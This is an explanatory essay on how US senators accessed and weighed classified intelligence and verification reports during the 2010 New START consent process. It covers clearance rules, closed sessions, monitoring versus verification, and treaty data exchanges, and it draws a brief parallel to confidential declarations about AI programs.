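# How the US Senate saw classified material on New START in 2010, and what that implies for confidential AI declarations

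## How the Senate consents to a treaty and reads secret documents

New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in Prague on April 8, 2010, capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles (intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers) and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both countries had seven years to meet these limits, and the treaty was to last ten. It replaced START, a 1991 treaty with much higher ceilings (6,000 warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles), which expired on December 5, 2009, while the two governments were still negotiating its successor. *The New START Treaty* (Woolf, 2011), an overview from Congress's research staff, the Congressional Research Service, lists the means each side had for checking on the other: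 its own satellites and other remote sensors, a shared database of weapons and their locations, notifications, and on-site inspections.

New START needed the Senate's approval, and part of the evidence for it was secret. Senators could read a classified estimate, closed to the public, of how well US intelligence agencies could monitor Russian forces. They had to weigh that evidence in private, then debate and vote in public. Legislators would face much the same difficulty if governments ever agreed to exchange confidential declarations about their AI computing facilities, training runs, models or safeguards.

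### From signature to consent

Under Article II of the Constitution, the President makes treaties with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, and two-thirds of the senators present must agree. That means 67 votes if all 100 are present, and fewer if some are absent. In December 2010 the Democrats and the two independents who sat with them held 58 seats, so with every senator present the treaty needed at least nine Republican votes. The Senate only consents to a treaty, though people often say it "ratifies" one. The President ratifies it afterwards, and New START took effect when the two governments exchanged their instruments of ratification.

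Senators vote on a resolution of advice and consent, also called the resolution of ratification, which is a separate text from the treaty. It gives them room to say yes with strings attached. A condition in the resolution binds the President. An understanding records how the United States reads some provision of the treaty, and a declaration states the Senate's opinion or intent without binding anyone. (It has nothing in common, apart from the name, with the declarations that states make to each other about their weapons or their AI programs.)

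Obama sent New START to the Senate on May 13, 2010, five weeks after he signed it. He enclosed an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, its protocol and its annexes, according to *The New START Treaty* (2010), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report to the full Senate. The committee approved a resolution by 14 votes to 4 on September 16 and issued the report on October 1. The full Senate debated the treaty in mid-December and consented on December 22, by 71 votes to 26. Both houses of the Russian parliament approved the treaty in late January 2011, and it entered into force on February 5.

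For fourteen months after START ended, neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's missiles. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told the committee that without the new treaty there would be no limits on Russian forces and the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing", which he called the worst of both worlds. His planners would have to guess, and might then build too little or too much.

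Three committees worked on the treaty. Foreign Relations, which handles treaties under the Senate's rules, wrote the resolution, with 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations. Five Republican members, James Risch, Jim DeMint, John Barrasso, Roger Wicker and James Inhofe, set out their objections in minority views at the back of the committee's report. The Armed Services Committee also held hearings, and its views fill about fourteen pages of the same report. The views of the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the agencies that would have to monitor Russian forces from a distance, take up less than a page.

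The Intelligence Committee probably left little public record because it does most of its work behind closed doors. Woolf mentions hearings only by Foreign Relations and Armed Services, but a later Congressional Research Service paper, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, reports that all three committees held "hearings and briefings".

### Who may read a classified document

The US government classifies information at three levels, defined in an executive order of December 2009 (Congressional Research Service, *Security Clearance Process*, 2023). Information is Confidential if its disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The agency that owns the information picks the level. Extra restrictions apply to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods,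 and to Special Access Programs, which protect particular military or intelligence projects. To read classified material, an ordinary official needs a clearance for the right level, granted after a background investigation, and a "need to know" the contents for the job.

Senators need no security clearance. The Constitution fixes the qualifications for their office, and adding another would require an amendment. By long custom, the government also treats people who hold constitutional offices as trustworthy enough to see secrets. According to an Air Force instruction quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, members of Congress gain access to compartmented information automatically on election. Members of the defense committees also have access to the Pentagon's special access programs, except a few that it considers extremely sensitive.

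Some reformers have proposed requiring security clearances for members of Congress. *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (Kaiser 2010) traces most of these proposals to the late 1980s, when Congress and the executive branch were accusing each other of leaks. Supporters thought clearances would reduce leaks and might make agencies more willing to share information. Opponents argued that investigating legislators would give an executive agency leverage over the body that is supposed to oversee it, and that Congress would end up with two classes of members. The objection about two classes is strong for treaties, since every senator has an equal vote on consent.

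Senators with equal access to a secret document may have unequal help in understanding it. Their staff need clearances and must sign nondisclosure agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) reports that, under the Senate's security manual of November 2020, each senator may have up to two cleared personal aides, and members of Armed Services or Foreign Relations may have a third. The caps may have been different in 2010. Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*, written after the US strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, reports that only the staff of key national security committees could then hold clearances for compartmented material. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut counted 37 senators out of 100 who had such an aide. The other 63 could read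 a compartmented paper themselves but couldn't discuss it with anyone on their own staff.

Secret documents go through the Office of Senate Security, which the Senate created in 1987, inside the office of the Secretary of the Senate, to bring their handling under one set of rules. Under the text that defines its duties, reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, the office is responsible for receiving, controlling, storing, transmitting and destroying classified information addressed to the Senate or its members. It also processes clearance requests for staff. According to Kaiser, the office's manual binds every Senate employee but not senators.

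Under the 2020 manual, offices may keep Secret and Confidential papers in approved safes, but no senator may store Top Secret papers in a personal office or discuss anything above Secret there. A senator who wants to study a Top Secret paper therefore has to go where it is kept, usually without the notes, advisers and time available for ordinary reading.

Under its current rules, the Intelligence Committee must remind any senator from outside the committee who receives classified material from it of the duty to protect that material. Its security director must also record what each senator received. The record can't show how carefully anyone read the material.

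### What a senator may repeat

Unlike members of the House of Representatives, senators do not swear an oath not to disclose classified information. They are instead restrained by the Senate's own discipline. Under paragraph 5 of Rule XXIX, printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 110th Congress*, a senator who discloses the "secret or confidential business or proceedings" of the Senate or its committees can be expelled, and an employee can be dismissed and punished for contempt. The Ethics Committee must also investigate unauthorized disclosures of intelligence information that came from the Intelligence Committee.

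The Constitution gives senators strong protection outside the Senate. Its Speech or Debate Clause provides that members "shall not be questioned in any other place" for what they say in either house. The Congressional Research Service's *The Speech or Debate Clause* (2012) describes this as immunity for legislative acts. The leading case concerns the Pentagon Papers, a leaked classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska read from them to a subcommittee and placed them in the public record, and a grand jury then summoned one of his aides. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the clause covered the subcommittee reading and the aide's help with it, but not Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers. Immunity thus covers even reading stolen classified material into a subcommittee's record, according to the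 Heritage Foundation's *Speech and Debate Clause*, but it would not cover the same words in a book or a press interview.

So a senator who quoted a secret estimate in a floor speech in 2010 would have risked their career but would have been very unlikely to face prosecution. These rules did not stop senators from saying that they had read the estimate and would vote a certain way because of it, since the rules protect the estimate's contents and such a statement reveals very little of them.

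Senators can discuss the contents with each other in closed session. Any senator may move to hold one, and if another seconds the motion, the Senate must go into closed session at once, without debate. The press, the public and most staff must leave the chamber. The Senate routinely debated treaties in secret until 1929. *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*, a Congressional Research Service report, counts 57 secret Senate sessions from then to the end of 2014. They include one on the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 1988, one on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and one on New START on December 20, 2010, two days before the vote. A member who reveals what happened in a closed session may lose seniority, be fined or be expelled. The transcript goes to the Office of Senate Security and later to the National Archives, and it stays sealed unless the Senate votes to release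 it.

### Monitoring and verification

Much of the secret material concerned how well the United States could check on Russia. In the debate, monitoring and verification had different meanings, though outsiders tend to treat them as the same thing. Monitoring means collecting and analyzing information about what the other party does. Verification means using that information to judge whether the other party is complying and whether a violation would be detected in time to respond.

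*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report, divides monitoring and verification into steps. Analysts start with the treaty's text to learn what to look for. Satellites, radars and inspectors then gather data, which analysts sort and compare across sources, trying to resolve anything unclear. Political leaders then decide whether the findings amount to compliance and, if not, what to do about it. The Service calls this judgment "essentially a political, rather than technical, process" because the evidence always has some gaps.

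A country can monitor another's weapons well and still be unable to verify that it is complying with a treaty. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the US and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each. At the time, the US was monitoring Russian bases with satellites and with inspections under START. But the Moscow Treaty had no agreed definition of the warheads it limited, so each side declared its own count and the other could not confirm it. The limit also applied only on December 31, 2012, so neither side could violate it before then.

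New START's wording also changed the monitoring task. Under START the two sides counted each other's launchers and credited every missile of a given type with an agreed number of warheads, so an analyst could work out the warhead total by counting silos. Under New START they count the warheads actually on each deployed missile, as Woolf explains, and a photograph of a closed silo can't show that number. Up to 18 inspections a year let each side check some of the other's figures on site.

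Conversely, a treaty with patchy monitoring can still pass as verifiable. For example, a treaty might allow each side 5,000 tanks, with monitoring that could miss a hundred extra tanks hidden in barns but would surely detect a thousand. A defense minister could still accept the treaty if a hundred extra tanks would make no difference in a war and the army would have time to respond to a thousand. American officials reasoned this way in the 1970s when they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them.

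The Reagan administration found that standard too lax. It wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller violations, because it argued that a country seen to cheat at will gains politically even without a military advantage. In practice the two standards sounded much alike. When Paul Nitze, an adviser and negotiator under Reagan, defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to senators in 1988, he claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time undetected.

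Both standards depend on guesses about the other side's motives and on one's own readiness to respond. Many critics of the Cold War treaties thought detecting a violation would not help, because the United States would lack the will or the weapons to answer it. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense in 2002, saw no need for detailed verification measures in the Moscow Treaty, since he thought neither side had an interest in cheating. Two senators could therefore read the same classified estimate, agree with everything in it about monitoring, and still disagree about whether New START was verifiable.

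## The classified intelligence estimate and verification reports of summer 2010

For seven weeks after Obama submitted New START in May 2010, Senate committees held hearings without the intelligence agencies' classified estimate of how well they could monitor Russia. At the Armed Services Committee's first hearing on the treaty, on June 17, its senior Republican, John McCain of Arizona, told the witnesses that senators would have a better sense of whether the treaty was verifiable once the new estimate arrived (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The New START and the Implications for National Security*, 2011).

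John Kerry, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had announced that he wanted the committee to vote before the August recess. On June 29 seven members, all the committee's Republicans except Richard Lugar of Indiana, wrote to him that the Senate still lacked the estimate, the State Department's assessment of whether the treaty could be verified, and five State Department reports on how other countries were complying with their arms control obligations. Even if the documents came quickly, they wrote, senators would have little time to consider them. The committee printed the letter in its October report.

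### The estimate

The US intelligence agencies assessed their own ability to monitor New START in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which is a formal joint judgment. The fullest public account of the estimate's path through the Senate comes from Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee. In *New START Treaty*, a floor speech of December 15, Feinstein (2010) recalled that the agencies finished drafting the estimate in June and that her committee received a copy on June 30, the day after the Republicans' letter. Members therefore had time to study it before and after the July 4 break.

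In July senior intelligence officials testified to the committee about the estimate. Feinstein said none of them questioned its validity or judgments. This is limited reassurance, because the estimate was the joint view of the agencies they came from. The committee then sent the agencies more than 70 written questions and got detailed answers, which are also secret. Its staff took part in more than a dozen meetings and briefings, mostly on monitoring and collection, and the committee reviewed what the agencies had written about monitoring earlier treaties. Feinstein also spoke with three Directors of National Intelligence: Dennis Blair, David Gompert and James Clapper.

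Senators outside the committee could also read the estimate, and Feinstein urged them to, but they had not spent weeks questioning the people who produced it, as members of her committee had.

Very little about the estimate's contents is public. Feinstein said that it deals in detail with whether 18 inspections a year are enough, and she concluded from it and from "other assessments" that the agencies could monitor the treaty effectively. The Washington Times (2010) had reported on July 20 that analysts had "raised questions about whether Russian cheating could be detected", but it named no source for this and quoted nothing from the estimate to support it. The two descriptions are compatible, since an agency can doubt that it would catch every violation and still think its monitoring good enough overall. Nobody without access to the text can tell which description is closer to it.

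On December 20, the day of the Senate's closed session on the treaty, The Washington Times (2010) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had produced a new NIE on the treaty "earlier this month". That timing is almost certainly wrong. Five days earlier, Feinstein had told the Senate about a single estimate on monitoring, finished in June. Carl Levin, the Michigan Democrat who chaired Armed Services, wrote in September that his committee had received a briefing on the estimate on July 14, and the newspaper's July story also mentions it.

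The agencies may have sent Congress another paper late in the year, which could explain the confusion. Feinstein quoted a November 18 *Washington Times* article which said that the agencies were telling Congress they would need more spy satellites over Russia without a treaty. Nothing else on the public record points to a second estimate, and the one senators could consult before the December vote was about six months old.

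### The State Department's report

The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* section, which dates from 1977, requires the Secretary of State to tell Congress, for every arms control agreement the United States concludes, "the degree to which the components of such agreement can be verified". The Secretary must assume that the other side could use every concealment method the agreement does not expressly prohibit, and could change its standard practices to make verification harder.

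New START permits some concealment. Article X bans concealment measures that impede verification, but it exempts "cover or concealment practices" at missile bases and deployment areas, as well as environmental shelters for weapons. The drafters took the exemption from the 1991 START treaty. When Secretary of State Hillary Clinton judged how far New START could be verified, the law required her to assume that Russia might use the exemption as fully as it could.

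The law does not set a minimum level of verifiability that a treaty must meet. Its stated aim was once to ensure that agreements could be "adequately verified", the phrase officials used for their standard in the 1970s. Congress removed the word "adequately" in 1999, and the Secretary now reports the degree to which an agreement can be verified. She could satisfy the law with a report that found parts of a treaty very hard to verify. She could also omit sensitive information about intelligence sources or methods, which the section does not require her to disclose.

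The department dated its report on New START July 12. The Foreign Relations Committee discussed it at a closed hearing on July 14, so the senators there had at most two days to read it beforehand. Part of the report appeared in a newspaper on July 20.

*The Washington Times* quoted from a section it had obtained and described as unclassified, although its story opens by calling the whole report classified. If the section was unclassified, whoever supplied it gave away no secret. In the quoted passage, the department argued that Russia would gain little from cheating or from breakout, a rapid build-up beyond the treaty's limits. "Any Russian cheating", it wrote, "would have little effect if any" on the ability of US forces to strike back after a nuclear attack. The United States could also respond by "uploading", or putting stored warheads back on missiles and bombers that carry fewer than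 they can hold.

The published passage was about how much a violation would matter, not whether it would be detected. The law requires an assessment of how far the treaty can be verified, and "effective" verification depends on both that and the significance of a violation. The newspaper also reported the department's view that spy satellites and other technical intelligence would deter cheating, but the only argument made public in any detail did not depend on secret intelligence.

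The department's judgment that cheating would be of little consequence drew the sharpest attack. At an Armed Services hearing on July 20, McCain asked General Kevin Chilton, the commander of US nuclear forces, whether he agreed with it. Chilton said he did. If so, McCain replied, "what's the point in having a treaty?" Chilton then amended his answer, saying that cheating would have an effect but that the United States was in a good position under the treaty and would detect significant cheating. Christopher Bond of Missouri, the Republican vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, sided with McCain and complained that the Senate was rushing ahead before Congress could properly evaluate the agencies' assessment.

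McCain's objection to the passage as written is reasonable. If no amount of Russian cheating could weaken the American deterrent, then the limit on Russian warheads adds little to American safety, and the treaty has to be justified by something else, such as the information inspections would provide. The department also made that case, and according to the newspaper it expected the treaty to bring an "improved understanding" of Russian nuclear forces.

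A third set of documents concerned Russia's past conduct. The Secretary of State must also report, with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence, on whether other countries are keeping their arms control obligations. In the last such report, from 2005, the State Department listed long-standing disputes over START, including Russian covers on the front ends of missiles that sometimes kept American inspectors from confirming the number of warheads underneath. The overdue reports reached the Senate in the week before July 20, according to *The Washington Times*, and the State Department promised unclassified versions soon. But the Foreign Relations Committee describes a single report, covering START from 2005 until it expired in December 2009.

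All the reports that the Republicans had listed in their June 29 letter arrived within about three weeks, but the full negotiating record, which they had also requested, did not. The committee voted on September 16, after the recess, so its members had 11 weeks with the estimate and about nine with the other reports. The five Republicans who wrote the minority views still complained of delay. Their stronger argument was that the administration had called for speed while holding back the reports that senators needed to question its witnesses.

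### The Gates letter

On July 30, ten days after the exchange between McCain and Chilton, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates wrote a letter to the Foreign Relations Committee summarizing his department's view of how much Russian cheating or a breakout would matter militarily. Gates described this judgment as "based on" the NIE, and the letter is the closest thing in print to an official conclusion drawn from the estimate. The committee quoted it at length and attached the unclassified text to its report.

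Gates, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of US nuclear forces all judged that Russia could not achieve militarily significant cheating or breakout under New START, because of the treaty's verification measures and the strength of the American forces that would remain. Gates wrote that submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive however many warheads Russia had, and that extra Russian warheads would reduce the survival of land-based missiles only marginally. If Russia cheated for political advantage, the United States could quickly put more submarines and bombers on alert and load more warheads.

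Gates's wording is close to that of the State Department's report. The department had written that cheating would have "little effect if any" on American second-strike forces, and Gates wrote that additional Russian warheads would have "little or no effect" on them. He also addressed the question McCain had put to Chilton. Any cheating, he wrote, could endanger the treaty, future arms control agreements and cooperation with Russia on other matters. He said the administration would raise any sign of it with Moscow at once, take it to higher levels if that failed, and keep the Senate informed.

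Gates's conclusion probably depended less on the secret estimate than "based on" suggests. His first reason depends on how well inspectors and satellites would perform, which was the subject of the estimate. His second reason, that hidden submarines would survive however many weapons Russia had, would hold even if American monitoring were poor, and the public could assess it without a clearance. This made the letter useful in an open debate, but it also means that outsiders can infer almost nothing from Gates's confidence about how confident the intelligence agencies were.

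Gates's critics could cite his own public testimony against the letter. According to the minority views, he had conceded to the Foreign Relations Committee that the US ability to monitor the treaty would decline over time. The committee's majority also conceded that a Russian breakout may have larger strategic effects as both arsenals shrink, but it still found a breakout unlikely.

### Behind closed doors

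Senators could also question officials about the secret material in closed committee sessions. The table lists the sessions on the signed treaty that appear in the public record.

| Date in 2010 | Committee | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 8 | Foreign Relations | How the treaty was negotiated | Rose Gottemoeller, chief US negotiator; Edward Warner, who represented the Secretary of Defense in the talks |
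| July 14 | Foreign Relations | Monitoring and verification | Intelligence officials, not named; Gottemoeller |
| July 14 | Armed Services | The NIE | Andrew Gibb, National Intelligence Officer for weapons of mass destruction |
| July, day not given | Intelligence | The NIE | Senior intelligence officials, not named |
| July 15, partly open | Armed Services | Sustaining nuclear weapons under the treaty | Directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories; the chairman of JASON, a group of scientific advisers |
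| July 29 | Armed Services | Options for US forces | Warner; Michael Elliott, US Strategic Command |
| August 5 | Armed Services | Russian forces under the treaty | Robert Walpole, National Counterproliferation Center; Charles Monson, National Intelligence Council |

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's notice for its July hearing, *The New START Treaty (Treaty Doc. 111-5)* (2010), is headed "TOP SECRET/CLOSED" and gives the time, the room and Gottemoeller's name. In its October report, the committee said the hearing covered the National Intelligence Estimate, the verification report and the compliance report. The Armed Services Committee received its briefing on the estimate the same day as the hearing.

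Most of the detail about the Armed Services Committee comes from a letter Levin sent to Kerry and Lugar on September 14. He named the witnesses at his committee's three closed briefings and said they were accompanied by representatives of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Intelligence Council, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy. The letter shows who briefed the senators on Russian forces and on what day, but not what they said.

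Several of the witnesses had a stake in the treaty they were explaining. Gottemoeller, who testified on July 14 as the State Department's assistant secretary for verification, had led the team that negotiated it. One of the two witnesses on US forces on July 29 had also been on that team. The other, Michael Elliott of Strategic Command, almost certainly had been too, since he appears to be the "Mike Elliot" whom Feinstein met at the talks in Geneva. These witnesses knew the treaty as well as anyone, but senators who wanted a judgment from outside the negotiating team had to look to the intelligence agencies. The NIE was therefore more valuable to them than another official paper in favor of the treaty would have been.

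After the July 29 briefing, the five Republican opponents argued in the minority views that senators should have seen the analysis that Strategic Command gave the Pentagon on the treaty's limits. They also quoted an answer from Gates that nobody had asked the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military balances, to assess those numbers. Two of the five, Roger Wicker and James Inhofe, also sat on Armed Services, so they could have attended the briefing. If they did, they heard a Strategic Command official describe the options for US forces and still thought the Senate needed the analysis behind them. Senators can question an official at a briefing, but they cannot study the underlying analysis at their own pace or show it to a cleared aide.

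### Two letters in a safe

Foreign Relations asked the Armed Services and Intelligence committees for their views. Levin and McCain replied for Armed Services with letters that disagreed in places, and Foreign Relations printed both in full. Feinstein and Bond replied for Intelligence with classified letters. In its public report, Foreign Relations said only that it had received letters giving their views on the treaty, and that senators could read them in the Office of Senate Security.

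The paragraph does not disclose that Feinstein backed the treaty and Bond opposed it. It also does not mention the hearing, the questions or the staff work, most of which became public only with Feinstein's speech two and a half months later. She said then that her letter set out her floor arguments in more detail.

Kerry's committee listed the two letters among the materials it used to conclude that New START was "effectively verifiable", and any senator could read them. The public can see that the committee relied on the letters but cannot read them, because they are classified.

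### What the same committee published in 1992

The Intelligence Committee had been more open about the first START treaty. When the Senate took up that treaty in 1992, the committee reviewed how well US intelligence could monitor it, largely as it would later do for New START, and published a report while the Senate was still considering the treaty. The chairman, David Boren of Oklahoma, told the Senate on September 18 that the members had voted unanimously to issue the report (Boren 1992, *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty*). He said it covered, among other subjects, the effectiveness of US satellites and other remote sensors, the exchange of missile test data, and on-site inspections. The committee issued the report, *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (Senate Intelligence Committee 1992), 11 days later.

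Besides giving an overall verdict, the committee told the public that there would be "relatively low levels of monitoring confidence" about the range and arming of air-launched cruise missiles, and about how many of them a heavy bomber actually carried. It also named three places where the treaty's wording might cause disputes. One was the exemption for concealment practices at missile bases, which the committee noted neither side had defined. That same year Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, testified that the agencies would have trouble counting Russian warheads and mobile missiles held in reserve.

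The Senate Intelligence Committee had also published findings on arms treaties before 1992. Its *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) dealt with limits on underground nuclear tests. For SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range weapons, it published *Principal Findings by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, which warned that American reconnaissance could not provide absolute certainty and had sometimes led to underestimates of how fast strategic weapons were being deployed.

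The committee's habit of working in secret therefore can't fully explain its silence in 2010, since it had worked in secret on those treaties too. The split between its leaders may have made it harder to agree on a joint public text, though a committee can publish a divided report, as Foreign Relations did that October with minority views at the back. No official explanation is on the public record.

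In 2010 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee quoted the 1992 findings. It repeated Gates's earlier testimony about warheads and mobile missiles and added that "the same concerns exist today". It also wrote that under New START, as under START, it would be difficult to determine with certainty how many deployed warheads or reserve mobile missiles Russia had. The committee's statements do not show what the agencies wrote in the NIE. But the committee had read the estimate by then, and it is hard to believe that it would have published the comparison if the estimate contradicted it.

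The committee offered the public an argument about odds rather than levels of confidence. Inspectors may check the warheads on up to ten Russian missiles a year, and each clean result makes widespread cheating less likely. Suppose one missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads and inspectors chose missiles at random. The chance that ten inspections would all miss the cheating is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. After thirty inspections over three years, it falls to about 4 percent. If only one missile in fifty carried extra warheads, the chance of missing the cheating for three years would still be about 55 percent. Frequent inspections are therefore likely to expose large schemes but can easily miss small ones, which Gates's letter argued would not matter militarily.

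The committee admitted that inferences would be harder to draw in practice. If some missiles of a type carry more warheads than others, a single missile with too many could be a clerical error. Submarines and mobile missiles may also be away from base when inspectors come. The committee still thought that a few years of clean inspections would give the United States confidence, because Russia would be unlikely to break a major limit unless the odds of being caught were quite low. Feinstein told her colleagues that the NIE covers the adequacy of the inspections in detail, but any assessment the agencies made of the odds of catching a violation remains classified.

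## The treaty data senators had before the vote, and the data that did not yet exist

New START obliged Russia to give the United States a detailed list of its long-range nuclear forces. Senators could not read this list alongside the intelligence estimate before they voted in 2010, because Russia had not yet supplied it. Article VII of the treaty provides for a shared database, but the two governments had until 45 days after the treaty took effect to exchange the first data. It took effect on February 5, 2011, so the deadline was March 22, three months after the Senate's vote.

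The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the 45 days gave each side time to prepare its figures in the treaty's new categories of data. The figures also had to be current as of the day the treaty took effect, so neither government could have finished them while senators were still debating.

### What the Senate received in May

Senators could see what kinds of data Russia would have to declare. The U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), the printed version of Obama's submission, contains the State Department's account of Part Two of the protocol. For the treaty's database, Part Two requires each side to report how many missiles, launchers and bombers it has and at which bases, how many warheads its deployed missiles carry, the technical characteristics of each type of missile, and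 the places inspectors may visit.

Before the vote, senators had the treaty's data form with the answers left blank, but a careful reader could still learn a good deal from it. Both sides list a submarine at its home base during an overhaul, even if it is in a shipyard elsewhere. The State Department explained that this keeps inspectors out of shipyards, which contain sensitive equipment that neither side could protect during a visit, and that satellites can generally keep track of submarines. The form also has no category for warheads in storage, which New START does not limit and which either side would load onto its missiles in a breakout.

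Some information was due before the vote. The two governments had agreed to apply parts of the treaty provisionally from the day of signing, including a requirement to exchange site diagrams within 45 days, by May 23, 2010. The diagrams show the layout of the facilities that inspectors may visit. Senators could have learned something from them about where inspectors could go, but not how many weapons they would find there. It is unclear whether Russia delivered its diagrams on time or whether any senator saw them.

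### The last figures from START

Russia made its last full declaration before the vote under the 1991 START treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START in Force; Missile Defense Looms*, the two countries had last exchanged full data in July 2009. START required an update every six months, but it expired that December, before the next one was due. When the Senate voted, the Russian figures were 17 months old.

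START's warhead totals were also based on a number assigned to each type of missile, not on counts of actual warheads. That number was usually the most warheads the type had carried in tests, according to the 2017 edition of the Congressional Research Service's overview of New START. If Russia had 40 missiles of a type listed at ten warheads each, START would count 400 warheads, even if each missile carried only six and the real total was 240.

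For bombers the difference ran the other way. START counted a Soviet bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as eight warheads, although it could carry as many as 16. New START counts every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. A senator would therefore have learned little by comparing Russia's last START total with the new limit of 1,550 warheads.

American inspectors had spent fifteen years visiting Russian bases under START, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that this had given the United States "a detailed understanding" of Russian forces. That was probably true of the missiles and their bases, but it was less true of the warheads. According to the Arms Control Association, Gottemoeller later pointed out that START had not given inspectors the right to confirm the actual number of warheads on a randomly selected missile. For that number, senators in 2010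 depended on American intelligence, including whatever the Armed Services Committee heard at its closed briefing on Russian forces in August.

### Russia's first totals

The negotiators chose the 45-day rule. They had arranged for site diagrams to be exchanged soon after signature, and they could have tried to do the same for the totals. They may have had good reasons not to. New START needed a fresh count of the warheads each side had actually loaded, and the negotiators were short of time because START's inspections had already ended. Still, exchanging even provisional totals at signature would have given senators Russia's own account of its forces eight months before the vote.

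In June 2011 the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance published a fact sheet, *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011), with three totals for each country as of the day the treaty took effect. Inside Defense, a news service that covers the Pentagon, reprinted the totals.

| Category | Treaty limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
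| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

Russia was already under two of the three limits and had seven years to remove the 65 launchers and bombers that put it over the third. The United States was over all three. Critics of New START had argued that Russia would probably reduce its forces with or without a treaty, and these figures support their case, at least on who had to cut. The figures do much less to weaken General Chilton's argument that the United States needed the treaty to see what Russia was doing, because a country below a limit today can build up to it, or past it, a few years later.

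Perhaps none of this would have surprised senators who had attended the classified briefings, since American intelligence had its own count of Russian missiles. But they could not have compared that count with a Russian declaration under the new rules, which is one of the better ways to test both. If the two had differed by a hundred missiles, senators would have wanted to know why before they voted.

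Even if senators had received Russia's totals in the summer of 2010, they would have been reading unconfirmed claims. The State Department told the Senate that when one side includes data in the first exchange, this does not mean the other side agrees that the data are right. Inspections to check them could not begin until April 2011, 60 days after the treaty took effect.

### What the two sides exchanged from 2011

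In late March 2011 each government sent the other about 100 pages of data, according to Brookings' *One Year After New START's Signature*. Besides the three totals, the data covered the weapons at each base and the geographic coordinates of the sites. The two sides also had to put a unique identifier made of letters and numbers on every missile and heavy bomber covered by the treaty.

The United States can use the identifiers to follow a single missile for years. When Russia builds a new solid-fueled missile, it must notify the United States at least 48 hours before the missile leaves the factory, which helps American analysts know what their satellites are looking at. The missile may spend no more than 30 days in transit to another declared facility. When a crew lowers it into a silo, both the missile and the silo become "deployed", and Russia has five days to report the change. If technicians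 take the missile out for maintenance, both become "non-deployed", and Russia again has five days to report it. Inspectors can compare the identifier on a missile with the record. If they find a non-deployed missile somewhere other than its listed location, Russia has violated the treaty.

These notifications go through each government's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The State Department reported in its *New START Treaty Implementation Update* that the two countries had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications since the treaty took effect. They include a message each time a heavy bomber leaves its home country for more than 24 hours.

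The five-day rule does not cover changes in the number of warheads. Each side reports its warheads only in the full database update, due within 30 days after each six-month period ends. If Russia added warheads to some of its missiles just after a period began, it might not have to declare them for about seven months.

Inspections partly fill this gap. Each side may make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight more to places such as storage sites and test ranges, where it checks non-deployed weapons or confirms that the other side has converted or destroyed old ones. Inspectors check warhead counts on the first kind of visit. Before they choose a missile, their hosts must give them a list of the number of warheads on each missile at the base. The inspectors then pick one, and the hosts must show that its number is right. Because the hosts don't know in advance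 which missile the inspectors will pick, the check could expose a false figure anywhere on the list.

The list covers one base on one day. The regular updates give warhead totals, so an American analyst would have to combine up to ten such lists a year to learn how Russia had loaded its individual missiles. None of these lists existed in 2010. Gottemoeller said after the first inspections that the two countries were exchanging data on actual warhead loadings for the first time.

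The exchanges also depended on both governments wanting to continue them. According to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, a history of New START by a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States responded by suspending inspections and withholding its six-monthly data, notifications and missile test data. The treaty allowed an extension of at most five years beyond its original ten, which took it to February 2026.

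### Who may see the data

Article VII also limits what the two governments may publish. Paragraph 5 covers everything a government obtains while carrying out the treaty and gives both governments "the right to release to the public such data and information following agreement" in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body that discusses how the treaty is working. The United States therefore may not publish what its inspectors learn at a Russian base unless Russia agrees. Each side may publish data about its own weapons at any time.

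Paragraph 6 is stricter. Geographic coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams "shall not be released to the public unless otherwise agreed", with no exception for a country's own weapons. Paragraph 7, however, allows either government to publish both countries' totals under the three limits without asking the other.

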